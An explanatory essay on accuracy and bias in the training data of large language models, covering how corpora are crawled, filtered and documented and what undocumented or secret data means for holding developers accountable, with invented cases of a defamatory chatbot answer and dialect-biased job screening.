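# Accuracy and bias in the training data of large language models, and what they mean for accountability

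## How language models are made from text, and what accountability means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which small piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model gets this ability from its training data, a body of text far larger than any person could read. That text contains mistakes, rumours and prejudice, and some people and places hardly appear in it. Most developers (the companies or groups that train models) disclose little about what they used. When a model produces a falsehood about somebody, or treats one group of people worse than another, the people it harms may want to know where the fault came from and who has to answer for it. Answering these questions requires understanding how training turns text into a model and what it means to hold someone to account.

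### Predicting the next word

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". At the start of training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training software takes a real text, hides everything after a given point, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word. It then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next word more probable.

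The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. For example, if the next word is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the error is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. If training raises that probability to 60%, the error falls to about 0.5. Training repeats this step trillions of times to reduce the average error. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so a page with the wrong date for a battle pushes the model towards that date, just as a correct date would.

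Strictly, the model predicts tokens, not words. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at roughly three-quarters of a word. To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

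### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the text that developers collect for it is called a corpus. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, is one of the exceptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models released together with their data, code and training records. Their pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, or roughly 4.4 trillion words. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, one person reading without stopping would need about 35,500 years to get through the corpus.

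The figure is rough because part of the corpus is program code and mathematics, which people don't read at 238 words a minute, and because the team deliberately repeated some sources. The model was trained on their collection of mathematical web pages between four and five times, for example. About 76% of the tokens come from ordinary web pages that remained after automatic filters removed most of what the crawling software collected. Academic documents make up another 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks account for 0.04%, or about 15 of the 35,500 years of reading.

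Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the final stage. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any intermediate phase on text more specialised than the pretraining corpus. In midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to teach them to handle long documents. Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced.

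After these stages, a model can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that works through problems step by step, post-training had three parts. The model first learned from example answers, many of them generated by other models, again by next-token prediction. It then learned from pairs of answers, one better and one worse, with adjustments that favoured the better one. The third part was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks such as mathematical problems, software scored the attempts, and the training strengthened whatever had led to high scores.

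Post-training takes much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, about one for every 130 in pretraining. Post-training also takes less time. The larger model needed roughly 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine of those days. But it has a large influence on how the model answers, including its tone and what it declines to discuss. A fault in an answer could have started at any stage, so "training data" has to cover the text from all of them.

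Outsiders can find out more about Olmo 3 than about a typical model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, sorts models into three groups. Proprietary models stay on the company's own machines. Open-weight models can be downloaded by anyone, though usually without the data. Truly open-source models, which are rare, come with everything. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes an addition to the last group in November 2026, a suite of small models that went through the same stages on up to 5.07 trillion pretraining tokens. By comparison, OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the company's datasets as "trillions of tokens". Olmo 3 is therefore a good guide to how developers build a model, but a weaker guide to what any particular commercial model learned from.

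### What a model stores and what it looks up

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 64 gigabytes, while the pretraining text takes up 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token. The model is about 370 times smaller than that text, so it cannot contain all of it word for word. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that the parameters do not link back to the training data by default. Training on one web page changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and training on billions of other pages changes the same parameters.

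Most of the training text survives only through its effect on the model's weights, but a model can reproduce some passages more or less intact, especially ones that recur often in the data. OpenAI states that its models do not keep copies of the sentences they process, much as a teacher can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. This is a little too simple, because on the same page OpenAI says it removes duplicate content to reduce "the risk of repeating training data", and there would be no such risk if a model could never reproduce a passage.

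Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer, which is called retrieval. Software sends a query to a search engine and adds the text it finds to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then continues from the combined text. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish this from training, which changes the model's weights. Text supplied at the time of answering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before.

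The difference matters in at least two ways. One is age. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus stop at the end of 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so a correction that an editor made to an article in 2025 had no effect on what the model learned from Wikipedia. The model could find the correction only through retrieval. The other is checking. A retrieved page has an address, and a reader can open it and see whether the answer matches. A sentence that the model produces from its weights alone comes with no such address. (Retrieval does not take the training data out of the picture, because what the model learned still governs how it summarises the page in front of it.)

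### What accountability means

Ai2 presents its November models as part of a series meant to bring "greater transparency and accountability in AI". People often use those two words together, and sometimes as synonyms. Scholars of government distinguish between them, and most start from the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens published in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens wanted the term to have a specific meaning rather than serve as a general word of praise. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition is not limited to public bodies.

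On this account, accountability is a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum that the actor must answer to. The forum may be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a professional body or sometimes a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

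Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who require that a penalty at least be possible, since otherwise an account is only a "non-committal provision of information". But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because it covers bodies like ombudsmen, who in many countries get results without being able to punish anyone. Consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum.

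A language model cannot be the actor held accountable. It can generate an apology, but it has no obligations to anyone and faces no consequences. The actor could be the developer or the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model on other people. There are usually several candidates. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts often deal with it by treating the whole organisation as a single actor. That helps less when the contributors belong to different organisations, such as when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product.

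Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that publishes ethical principles and answers letters politely may have the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if someone can call the company to account even when it doesn't want to be. People are asking about the mechanism when they ask whether secret training data lets developers avoid accountability.

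Transparency means that outsiders can see the relevant information. Ettinger and colleagues published their corpus, so anyone can search it for errors, but publication alone does not give anyone the right to require Ai2 to justify keeping a page. Bovens treats openness as a very important precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information, but he does not consider it accountability if there is no forum.

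An audit is an independent examination of something against a stated standard, using evidence the auditor can check. The auditor reports findings, and other bodies decide what consequences follow. For example, a national audit office may examine a ministry's accounts and find that the ministry wasted money. The office usually cannot make the ministry change anything, but it reports to parliament, which can put pressure on the minister. How much an auditor of a language model can establish depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see.

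Legal liability is a duty in law to bear a cost or a penalty. It overlaps with accountability, since courts are among the forums that hold people to account, but either can occur without the other. A firm that settles a claim may pay the full sum without admitting or explaining anything. A parliament can question a minister about a failed policy and force a resignation even if the minister broke no law.

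### Two invented cases

Two cases will help to keep the argument concrete. Both are invented.

In the first, a resident of a small town asks a chatbot about a local councillor by name. The chatbot replies that a court convicted the councillor of taking bribes. There was no trial or conviction. Few web pages mention the councillor, and the chatbot did not search the web before it answered, so the statement came from the model's weights. The company that runs the chatbot also trained the model, so it is both developer and deployer.

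In the second, a chain of shops receives thousands of job applications and uses a language model to score them from one to ten. Applicants who score seven or more get an interview. Two applicants have the same experience and make the same points, but the one who writes in standard English scores eight and the one who writes in a minority dialect scores six. The same gap appears across many similar pairs. Neither the shops nor the company that trained the model asked for dialect to count. The March 2026 version of the UK government guidance *AI Insights* lists employment screening among the uses that start at a high level of risk, because the output influences decisions about groups that the law protects.

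The councillor knows whom to approach, and one sentence on a screen is enough to show that something went wrong. The company would have to explain how its model produced that sentence, which may not appear on any page in its corpus. The rejected applicant has no such evidence, because a single score of six does not show that anything went wrong. The pattern is visible only to someone who can compare many applications, which an applicant cannot do. If the shops compared them, they would find a gap in the scores, but they did not train the model and would have to ask the developer what text it had learned from.

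## The argument that undocumented training data defeats accountability

In the hiring case, even the developer might not know what text its model had learned from. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem documentation debt, meaning that the data is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The term already existed in software engineering, where it applies to code.

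They argue that without documentation, nobody can work out what the training data is like, and so nobody can try to reduce the harm it does. Documentation "allows for potential accountability", whereas undocumented data "perpetuates harm without recourse". They therefore recommend that developers budget for documentation when they plan a dataset, and collect only as much text as they can document thoroughly within that budget.

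The word "potential" matters because Bender and colleagues treat documentation as necessary for accountability, much as Bovens treats openness, but do not say it is enough. "Without recourse" is a stronger claim. It implies that the councillor in the first invented case has nowhere to turn unless the company documented its corpus, and Bender and colleagues give no example of a real person in that position. Bender (2021) was more cautious in slides for a talk that September, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, where she wrote of "potential for harm without recourse".

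The advice does not define "thorough", and how much text it permits depends on the definition. If people must read everything, a hundred people each reading 2,000 hours a year would get through about 2.9 billion words in a year. That is roughly the training text of BERT, a 2019 Google model whose dataset Bender and colleagues put at 16 gigabytes. It is about one fifteen-hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, so on this reading the advice would rule out practically every model now in use. But if a developer only has to answer a fixed set of questions about the corpus as a whole, the advice hardly limits size.

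### The full argument

Documentation debt is one part of a longer argument about training data and accountability. Bender and colleagues touch on several of its steps without setting it out in this form:

1. What a model says depends on its training data. This would be false if models that learned from very different text gave much the same answers, or if most faults came from the model's design.
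2. The training data contains errors and skews, meaning proportions that differ from those in a stated population. Someone could refute this by checking a fair sample of a corpus and finding it accurate and in proportion.
3. Outsiders do not know what is in the data. This fails if they can look up what a particular model learned from and find the errors and skews there.
4. Testing the model's outputs cannot make up for that ignorance. The counterexample would be an auditor who only puts questions to a model, yet finds its serious faults and measures them well enough for others to act.
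5. Nobody can trace a fault to its source in the data or cleanly remove it. To refute this, a researcher would need a method that picks out the pages behind a false answer, and a way to undo their effect without damaging the rest of the model.
6. So nobody can properly hold anyone accountable for what the model says. This doesn't follow if a court or regulator can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences without knowing what was in the data.

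Ignorance of the data would matter much less if tests of the output were good enough, so the argument needs both claims.

Outsiders may not know what is in the training data because nobody recorded where the text came from, because there is too much of it to read, or because the developer knows and won't tell. These problems can occur separately, and they have different remedies. Ai2 keeps nothing secret about Olmo 3's corpus, but no person has read it, while a company may have excellent records that it shows to nobody. The definition of documentation debt covers missing records and size but not secrecy, although Bender and colleagues mention in a footnote that the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is not openly available.

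### Records that nobody kept

In 2018 two groups proposed standard forms for recording what is in a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. The proposed datasheet has seven groups of questions, which cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. Some of the questions bear directly on accuracy and skew, including one about errors in the dataset and another about whether it is a representative sample of some larger set and how the creators checked.

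Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a similar form for language datasets that records more about the people involved. A data statement gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the writers and of anyone who labelled the text. It also names the specific variety of language, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California" rather than just "English". This information would help the rejected job applicant. Bender and Friedman give the example of an invented hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, whose disease-warning system throws away most local tweets because one of its components, trained on edited American and British English, classifies them as not English. A data statement for that component would have alerted the hospital to the mismatch between the training data and the local tweets.

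They also cite a real system that judged the tone of restaurant reviews and kept underrating Mexican restaurants. One coarse fact about the data was enough to explain the error, namely that part of the system had learned from general web text, in which the word "Mexican" often appears near negative words.

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information is available. Getting the information is harder, and for web text nobody may know who the writers were. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet can expose its owner to lawsuits or give away trade secrets. When they tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also want people, not software, to write datasheets,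 because the work should make creators think about what they are doing. They warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. An auditor would still have to compare it with the data.

Neither form suits a web crawl very well. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *What's In My Big Data?* that a question such as whether each item has a label makes little sense for billions of web pages. Even so, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet.

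If a dataset's creators kept no records, someone else has to reconstruct them. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) did this for BookCorpus, a widely used collection of books. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the creators, sources and licences of 1,858 datasets for post-training. Download sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of these datasets, a share the team reduced to about 31% by searching papers and code repositories by hand. The sites also listed looser terms than the actual ones in 16% to 29% of cases, depending on the site, often because a contributor had mistaken the licence on accompanying code for a licence on the data.

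Finding out where the text came from was harder, because datasets are repackaged several times and later versions cite the previous package, not the original source. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to trace the sources, but 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not identified.

Much of the information that seems unrecorded is only scattered, and patient people can reassemble it. But they did this for fewer than two thousand datasets, with help from lawyers, and nobody could do it by hand for every page of a web crawl. Knowing a text's licence is also of limited use, because a licence covers who may use the text and has no bearing on whether the text is true.

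### Reading by machine

Elazar and colleagues built software to count and search the contents of corpora too large to read, and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. One large server could do the counting. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were exact duplicates. The English part of a crawl called mC4 contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers.

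The team also checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to estimate how often its software was wrong. In mC4, 92% of the supposed email addresses were real, but only 66% of the supposed phone numbers were. Toxic language was even harder to detect. A trained classifier put the share of toxic documents at between 1% and 16.5%, depending on the corpus, while a method based on a list of terms put it at between 0.01% and 16.6%, so their lowest estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

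Counting works for strings of characters but not for subject matter or quality, so researchers used language models to label those. *Organize the Web* (2025) calls running a large model over an entire corpus "extremely expensive", so it used a small model that imitated the large one's labels to sort 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Within four months, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, described 24 trillion tokens of web text in 23.6 billion documents, each labelled in twelve categories such as subject and depth of reasoning. The labelling took about a week on 512 chips, while one person reading without stopping would need about 144,000 years to get through the text.

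Since then the labels have become more detailed. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, labelled documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias and the presence of personal information, and processed about 500 million of them in three and a half hours on 3,936 chips. At that rate, labelling Olmo 3's corpus would take a little over a day. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a system that tagged 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts.

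These figures are a serious objection to the idea that a corpus can be too large to document afterwards. Size may have been a fair excuse in 2021, but a developer that can't say today what topics, languages or personal details its corpus contains has mostly chosen not to look. Some questions never required machine reading, because people can estimate how common a feature is to within about one percentage point by reading 10,000 randomly chosen documents, however big the corpus. One person reading full-time would need roughly twenty weeks to read that many of Olmo 3's training documents, which average about 1,150 words.

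The reply is that automatic labels contain errors of their own. Essential AI measured its labels with a statistic called kappa, which compares how often two labellers agree (P<sub>o</sub>) with how often they would agree by chance (P<sub>e</sub>):

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If two labellers would agree half the time by luck and actually agree 76% of the time, kappa is 0.52. The model that supplied Essential AI's training labels scored 0.88 on broad subject, which is good. It scored 0.52 on technical correctness, the lowest of its twelve categories and the one most relevant to whether a corpus contains errors. A much smaller model then learned from these labels and processed the full corpus.

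The comparison was also with other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and not with people. Idahl and colleagues also used a model for comparison, reporting an overall agreement score of 0.779 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their 18 properties do not include factual accuracy. A tidy, well-written page containing an invented conviction for the councillor could score well on every measure of quality.

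Hohensinner and colleagues also worry that labelling data with models whose own training data is secret may introduce new faults. If the labelling model had learned a bias against the job applicant's dialect, it might mark pages in that dialect as badly written. Anyone who relied on the labels would then miss the problem, or make it worse by filtering those pages out. Random errors largely average out over billions of documents, but errors like this don't. Labels also cover only the pages that remain after filtering. A datasheet includes a question about whether the creators saved the raw text, and if they didn't, nobody can later examine what they threw away.

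The objection still seems mostly right to me as a point about a corpus's general make-up, and mostly wrong about its truth.

Labels and samples can show roughly how much of a corpus is medical, commercial or in Spanish, but not how many of its statements are false. They would also miss the few pages that mention the councillor, but a person could find those in seconds by searching for the name, and then read them.

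### Data that developers keep secret

All of these methods need the training files. Elazar and colleagues identify two obstacles, the lack of public release and the size of corpora, and their software helps only with size. For six of the ten corpora they analyze, the model they list beside the corpus was trained on a somewhat different version, in some cases because the original was private. Someone who searches RedPajama for the councillor's name can find out whether it appears there, but can only guess whether it appears in Llama's training data.

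Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the major developers' secrecy to commercial interests. Mahari and colleagues add that closer scrutiny of copyright discourages people from acknowledging their sources. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to avoid recording where its text came from, as well as to avoid disclosing it. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, disclosure is declining as the datasets grow.

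Secrecy differs from the other two obstacles because it affects only outsiders and the developer can end it at will. If the company behind the councillor's chatbot kept its training text, it can search that text for the name. The public does not know what is in the data of most commercial models, but that does not mean nobody could find out. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require the public to know. A court or regulator that could make the company run the search and hand over the results would have the information it needed, even if the corpus stayed private.

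## Whose writing gets into the training data

Even if the company searched all its training text for the councillor's name, it would find only the pages that reached the corpus. People may not write online, a crawler may miss what they write, language-detection software may mislabel it, and a filter may discard it. The developer then decides how often to train the model on the remaining text. Each of these steps can change different groups' shares of the training text, and the changes multiply.

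### Who writes online

OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by following links that people had posted on Reddit, a discussion site. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives 71% and 59% for the same year. Bender and colleagues also cite surveys, recent as of 2021, in which 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls.

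These figures are old, and Wikipedia directly supplies very little of a current corpus. But developers have often used Wikipedia articles and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good writing when building filters to select training data. The habits of a fairly small group of editors and posters therefore help determine which of everyone else's pages are kept.

Bender and colleagues also conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population. The surveys can't establish this because they record people's age and sex, not their opinions. The evidence on why some people stop contributing is more direct. Bender and colleagues cite research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts.

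### What the crawler finds

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has regularly copied part of the public web since 2008 and gives the copies away. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains in that month's crawl. The accompanying map of links contains 134.2 million domains, so the crawler had found far more sites than it copied.

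Nobody has a list of every web page, but repeated crawls can be used to estimate how much one crawl misses. If a crawler picked pages at random and caught half of them each time, about half the pages in one crawl would turn up again in the next. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) applies this idea to a long-running archive of German academic websites, allowing for pages that disappear, and estimates that a single crawl captured about 46% of the addresses it could have reached. The true figure may be lower, because crawlers tend to return to the same well-connected pages, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

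Common Crawl chooses sites mainly by harmonic centrality. To score a site, it divides one by the number of links needed to reach it from each other site, then adds up the results, so a site that can be reached from many others in a few clicks scores highly. Ostendorff (2026) simulated the effect for the Common Crawl Foundation in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. When only 10% of the pages could be crawled, picking sites by centrality covered roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ke) as picking them at random, with little gain in quality. Depending on which automatic classifier judged quality, centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many good pages as random choice, while a crawler with perfect knowledge of each site would have found four to eight times as many.

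Bender and colleagues give the example of older people in Britain and the United States who lose out because they discuss age discrimination on personal blogs that few other sites link to.

Ostendorff proposes that the crawler fetch three pages from each site, score them with a classifier, and then copy more from the sites that score well. At small crawl budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page fetched as copying a little from every site. But the classifier's scores would then also affect which pages are collected in the first place. Researchers can still find pages that a filter removed in Common Crawl's archive, but the archive would not contain pages that the crawler never fetched.

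Common Crawl says that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for the addresses of websites in other languages. Vaughan counted 67 contributors and a little over 4,700 new addresses, a tiny number beside 2.1 billion pages, although each address can lead the crawler to many more. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that English appeared on about 61% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text in that month's crawl. The gap between these figures does not measure the crawler's bias, because the first is a share of sites and the second is a share of pages, many of them bilingual.

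The English training data is skewed towards the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, which Google made by filtering the April 2019 crawl and used to train its T5 model. Servers in the United States held 51.3% of a sample of its pages. Relative to the United States, India had 3.4% as many pages, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, though each of the four has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server abroad, but that can hardly explain why the United States had about three thousand times as many pages as Nigeria.

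None of this applies directly to the largest commercial models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders don't know how those crawlers choose pages.

### What language detection keeps

Developers usually sort pages by language early on. C4 includes only pages that a detector rated at least 99% likely to be in English. Common Crawl's detector can identify 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none.

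Text collected for a small language can also be mostly in other languages, even if the language detector rarely makes mistakes. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a certain language, and a detector finds all of those pages but also gives the same label to one in every 10,000 others. Out of ten million pages, it applies the label correctly to 100 and wrongly to about 1,000, so over 90% of the resulting collection is in other languages.

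For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 text collections, each covering one language in one of five public datasets, by reading up to 100 lines from each. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentences. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, 93% of lines were acceptable when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when every language counted equally. Two datasets of paired translations were much worse. In one, 19 of the 20 collections checked were less than half correct.

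These are rough figures, since the volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections and didn't always speak the language. But many of the faults were obvious even to those who didn't speak it, and an English speaker could check 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes. Some of these collections were released without anyone spending even that long checking them. The problem has persisted since 2021. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists unreliable language detection among the reasons filtering removes small languages and minority dialects.

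### What the filters remove

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's makers discarded any page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. The list came from a project to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this step and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. They sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The step was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of these that the team read, 22% of the pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

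The team also sorted pages by dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers built from tweets and US census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for the same dialect in twelve open corpora, several of them much newer. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 down to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. They also had three native speakers check texts from C4 that the dialect model had flagged. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of these texts, and in only 23% of those the model rated most likely to be in the dialect. Many of the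 rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

This weakens the 42% figure, because Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect model, and some of the text that the word list removed was presumably lyrics and spam. A small share of text in African American English also does not prove that few of the writers speak it, since people who speak it at home may write web pages in standard English. But text in the dialect does seem to be scarce, because the errors that the native speakers found would make the counts too high.

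Some developers still use blunt filters. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Besides blocking certain sites, they grouped the Russian text by topic and deleted every group with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The deleted groups made up about 5% of the Russian documents and presumably included ordinary writing on those subjects.

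Many developers now rely on quality filters, which score a page by how closely it resembles chosen examples. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish between two sets of text, one from Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, the other from unselected web pages. A page scores highly if it resembles the first set. They then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Student journalism suited the test because the kind of writing is similar everywhere, and each school's location shows whether the area is rich or poor, urban or rural.

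Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each factor on its own had a modest effect. The average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. All the local factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food.

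The filter did not select for accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

More recent filters show a similar pattern for dialect. Of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 gave African American English lower average scores than mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, so a narrow set of examples does not always produce the expected bias. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters also let most toxic text through.

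Developers accept these losses because filtering usually makes a better model for the same money. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied two well-known filtering methods to a sample of Common Crawl. RefinedWeb kept 13% of the text, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but larger models trained for long enough did best without it.

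If that holds at full scale, filters are a response to limited computing power, and developers may eventually drop them, though not soon. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. By the usual rule of thumb (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens), pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly a millionth of that. Their main test measured how well a model predicted English text, so it shows little about accuracy or smaller languages.

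### How often the model sees it

A developer can partly make up for these losses by training the model on some text more than once. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated the text in smaller languages up to about two and a half times. Their 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian became 22.9 billion, while 397.4 billion tokens of English were used once. This reduced the ratio of English to Latvian from about 41 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The team also gave the languages equal shares during the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training.

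The resulting model made as few as a tenth of the language errors that Google's similar-sized Gemma 2 made in some of the smaller languages, so developers can do a good deal to correct a skew. But it was only about level with its rivals on tests of factual knowledge, although it had also trained on much less text. Repeating Latvian text helps a model learn the grammar, but it doesn't add new Latvian writers or facts missing from the original pages.

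Few developers go this far. Bergmanis and colleagues note that about half the training data for EuroLLM, another model built for European languages, is in English, and 9% is in all the smaller European languages combined.

### A worked example

The table follows the pages of 1,000 hypothetical people, 100 of whom belong to a group with its own dialect, through each stage. Dodge and colleagues measured the word-list rates for African American and White-aligned English. The other rates are assumptions, though those for two stages have some basis. The crawler's rates average 46%, the figure estimated for German academic sites, and the quality filter's 16% is about the share that DCLM-Baseline keeps of the text that gets through RefinedWeb.

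| Stage | Rate for the group | Rate for the others | Group's total | Others' total | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pages written | 50 each | 100 each | 5,000 | 90,000 | 5.3% |
| Crawler finds | 30% | 47% | 1,500 | 42,300 | 3.4% |
| Language detection keeps | 80% | 95% | 1,200 | 40,185 | 2.9% |
| Word list keeps | 58% | 93.8% | 696 | 37,694 | 1.8% |
| Quality filter keeps | 12.5% | 16% | 87 | 6,031 | 1.4% |
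| Repetition | 2.5 times | once | 218 | 6,031 | 3.5% |

No single stage reduces the group's pages relative to everyone else's by more than half. Together, the stages up to the quality filter leave about an eighth of the pages the group would have kept if every group's pages had been removed at the same rate. Repeating the group's text two and a half times brings its share back to 3.5%, and reaching 10% would take nearly eight repetitions.

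The largest loss in this example happens before any developer is involved, because the group writes less online. A developer could fairly say that it didn't cause that part. It would be harder to say so about the word list. But someone who had only the finished corpus could at best measure the 1.4%, and would need records from every stage to find out where the rest went. Those records matter to the rejected job applicant, whose dialect may be rare in the model's training data for reasons that the developer could have changed. (Whether that rarity lowers the applicant's score is a separate question about how models learn.)

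### Text written by machines

Some of the text that crawlers collect has no human author, and this was already true in 2019. The largest single source in C4, a dataset built from a crawl that year, was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them.

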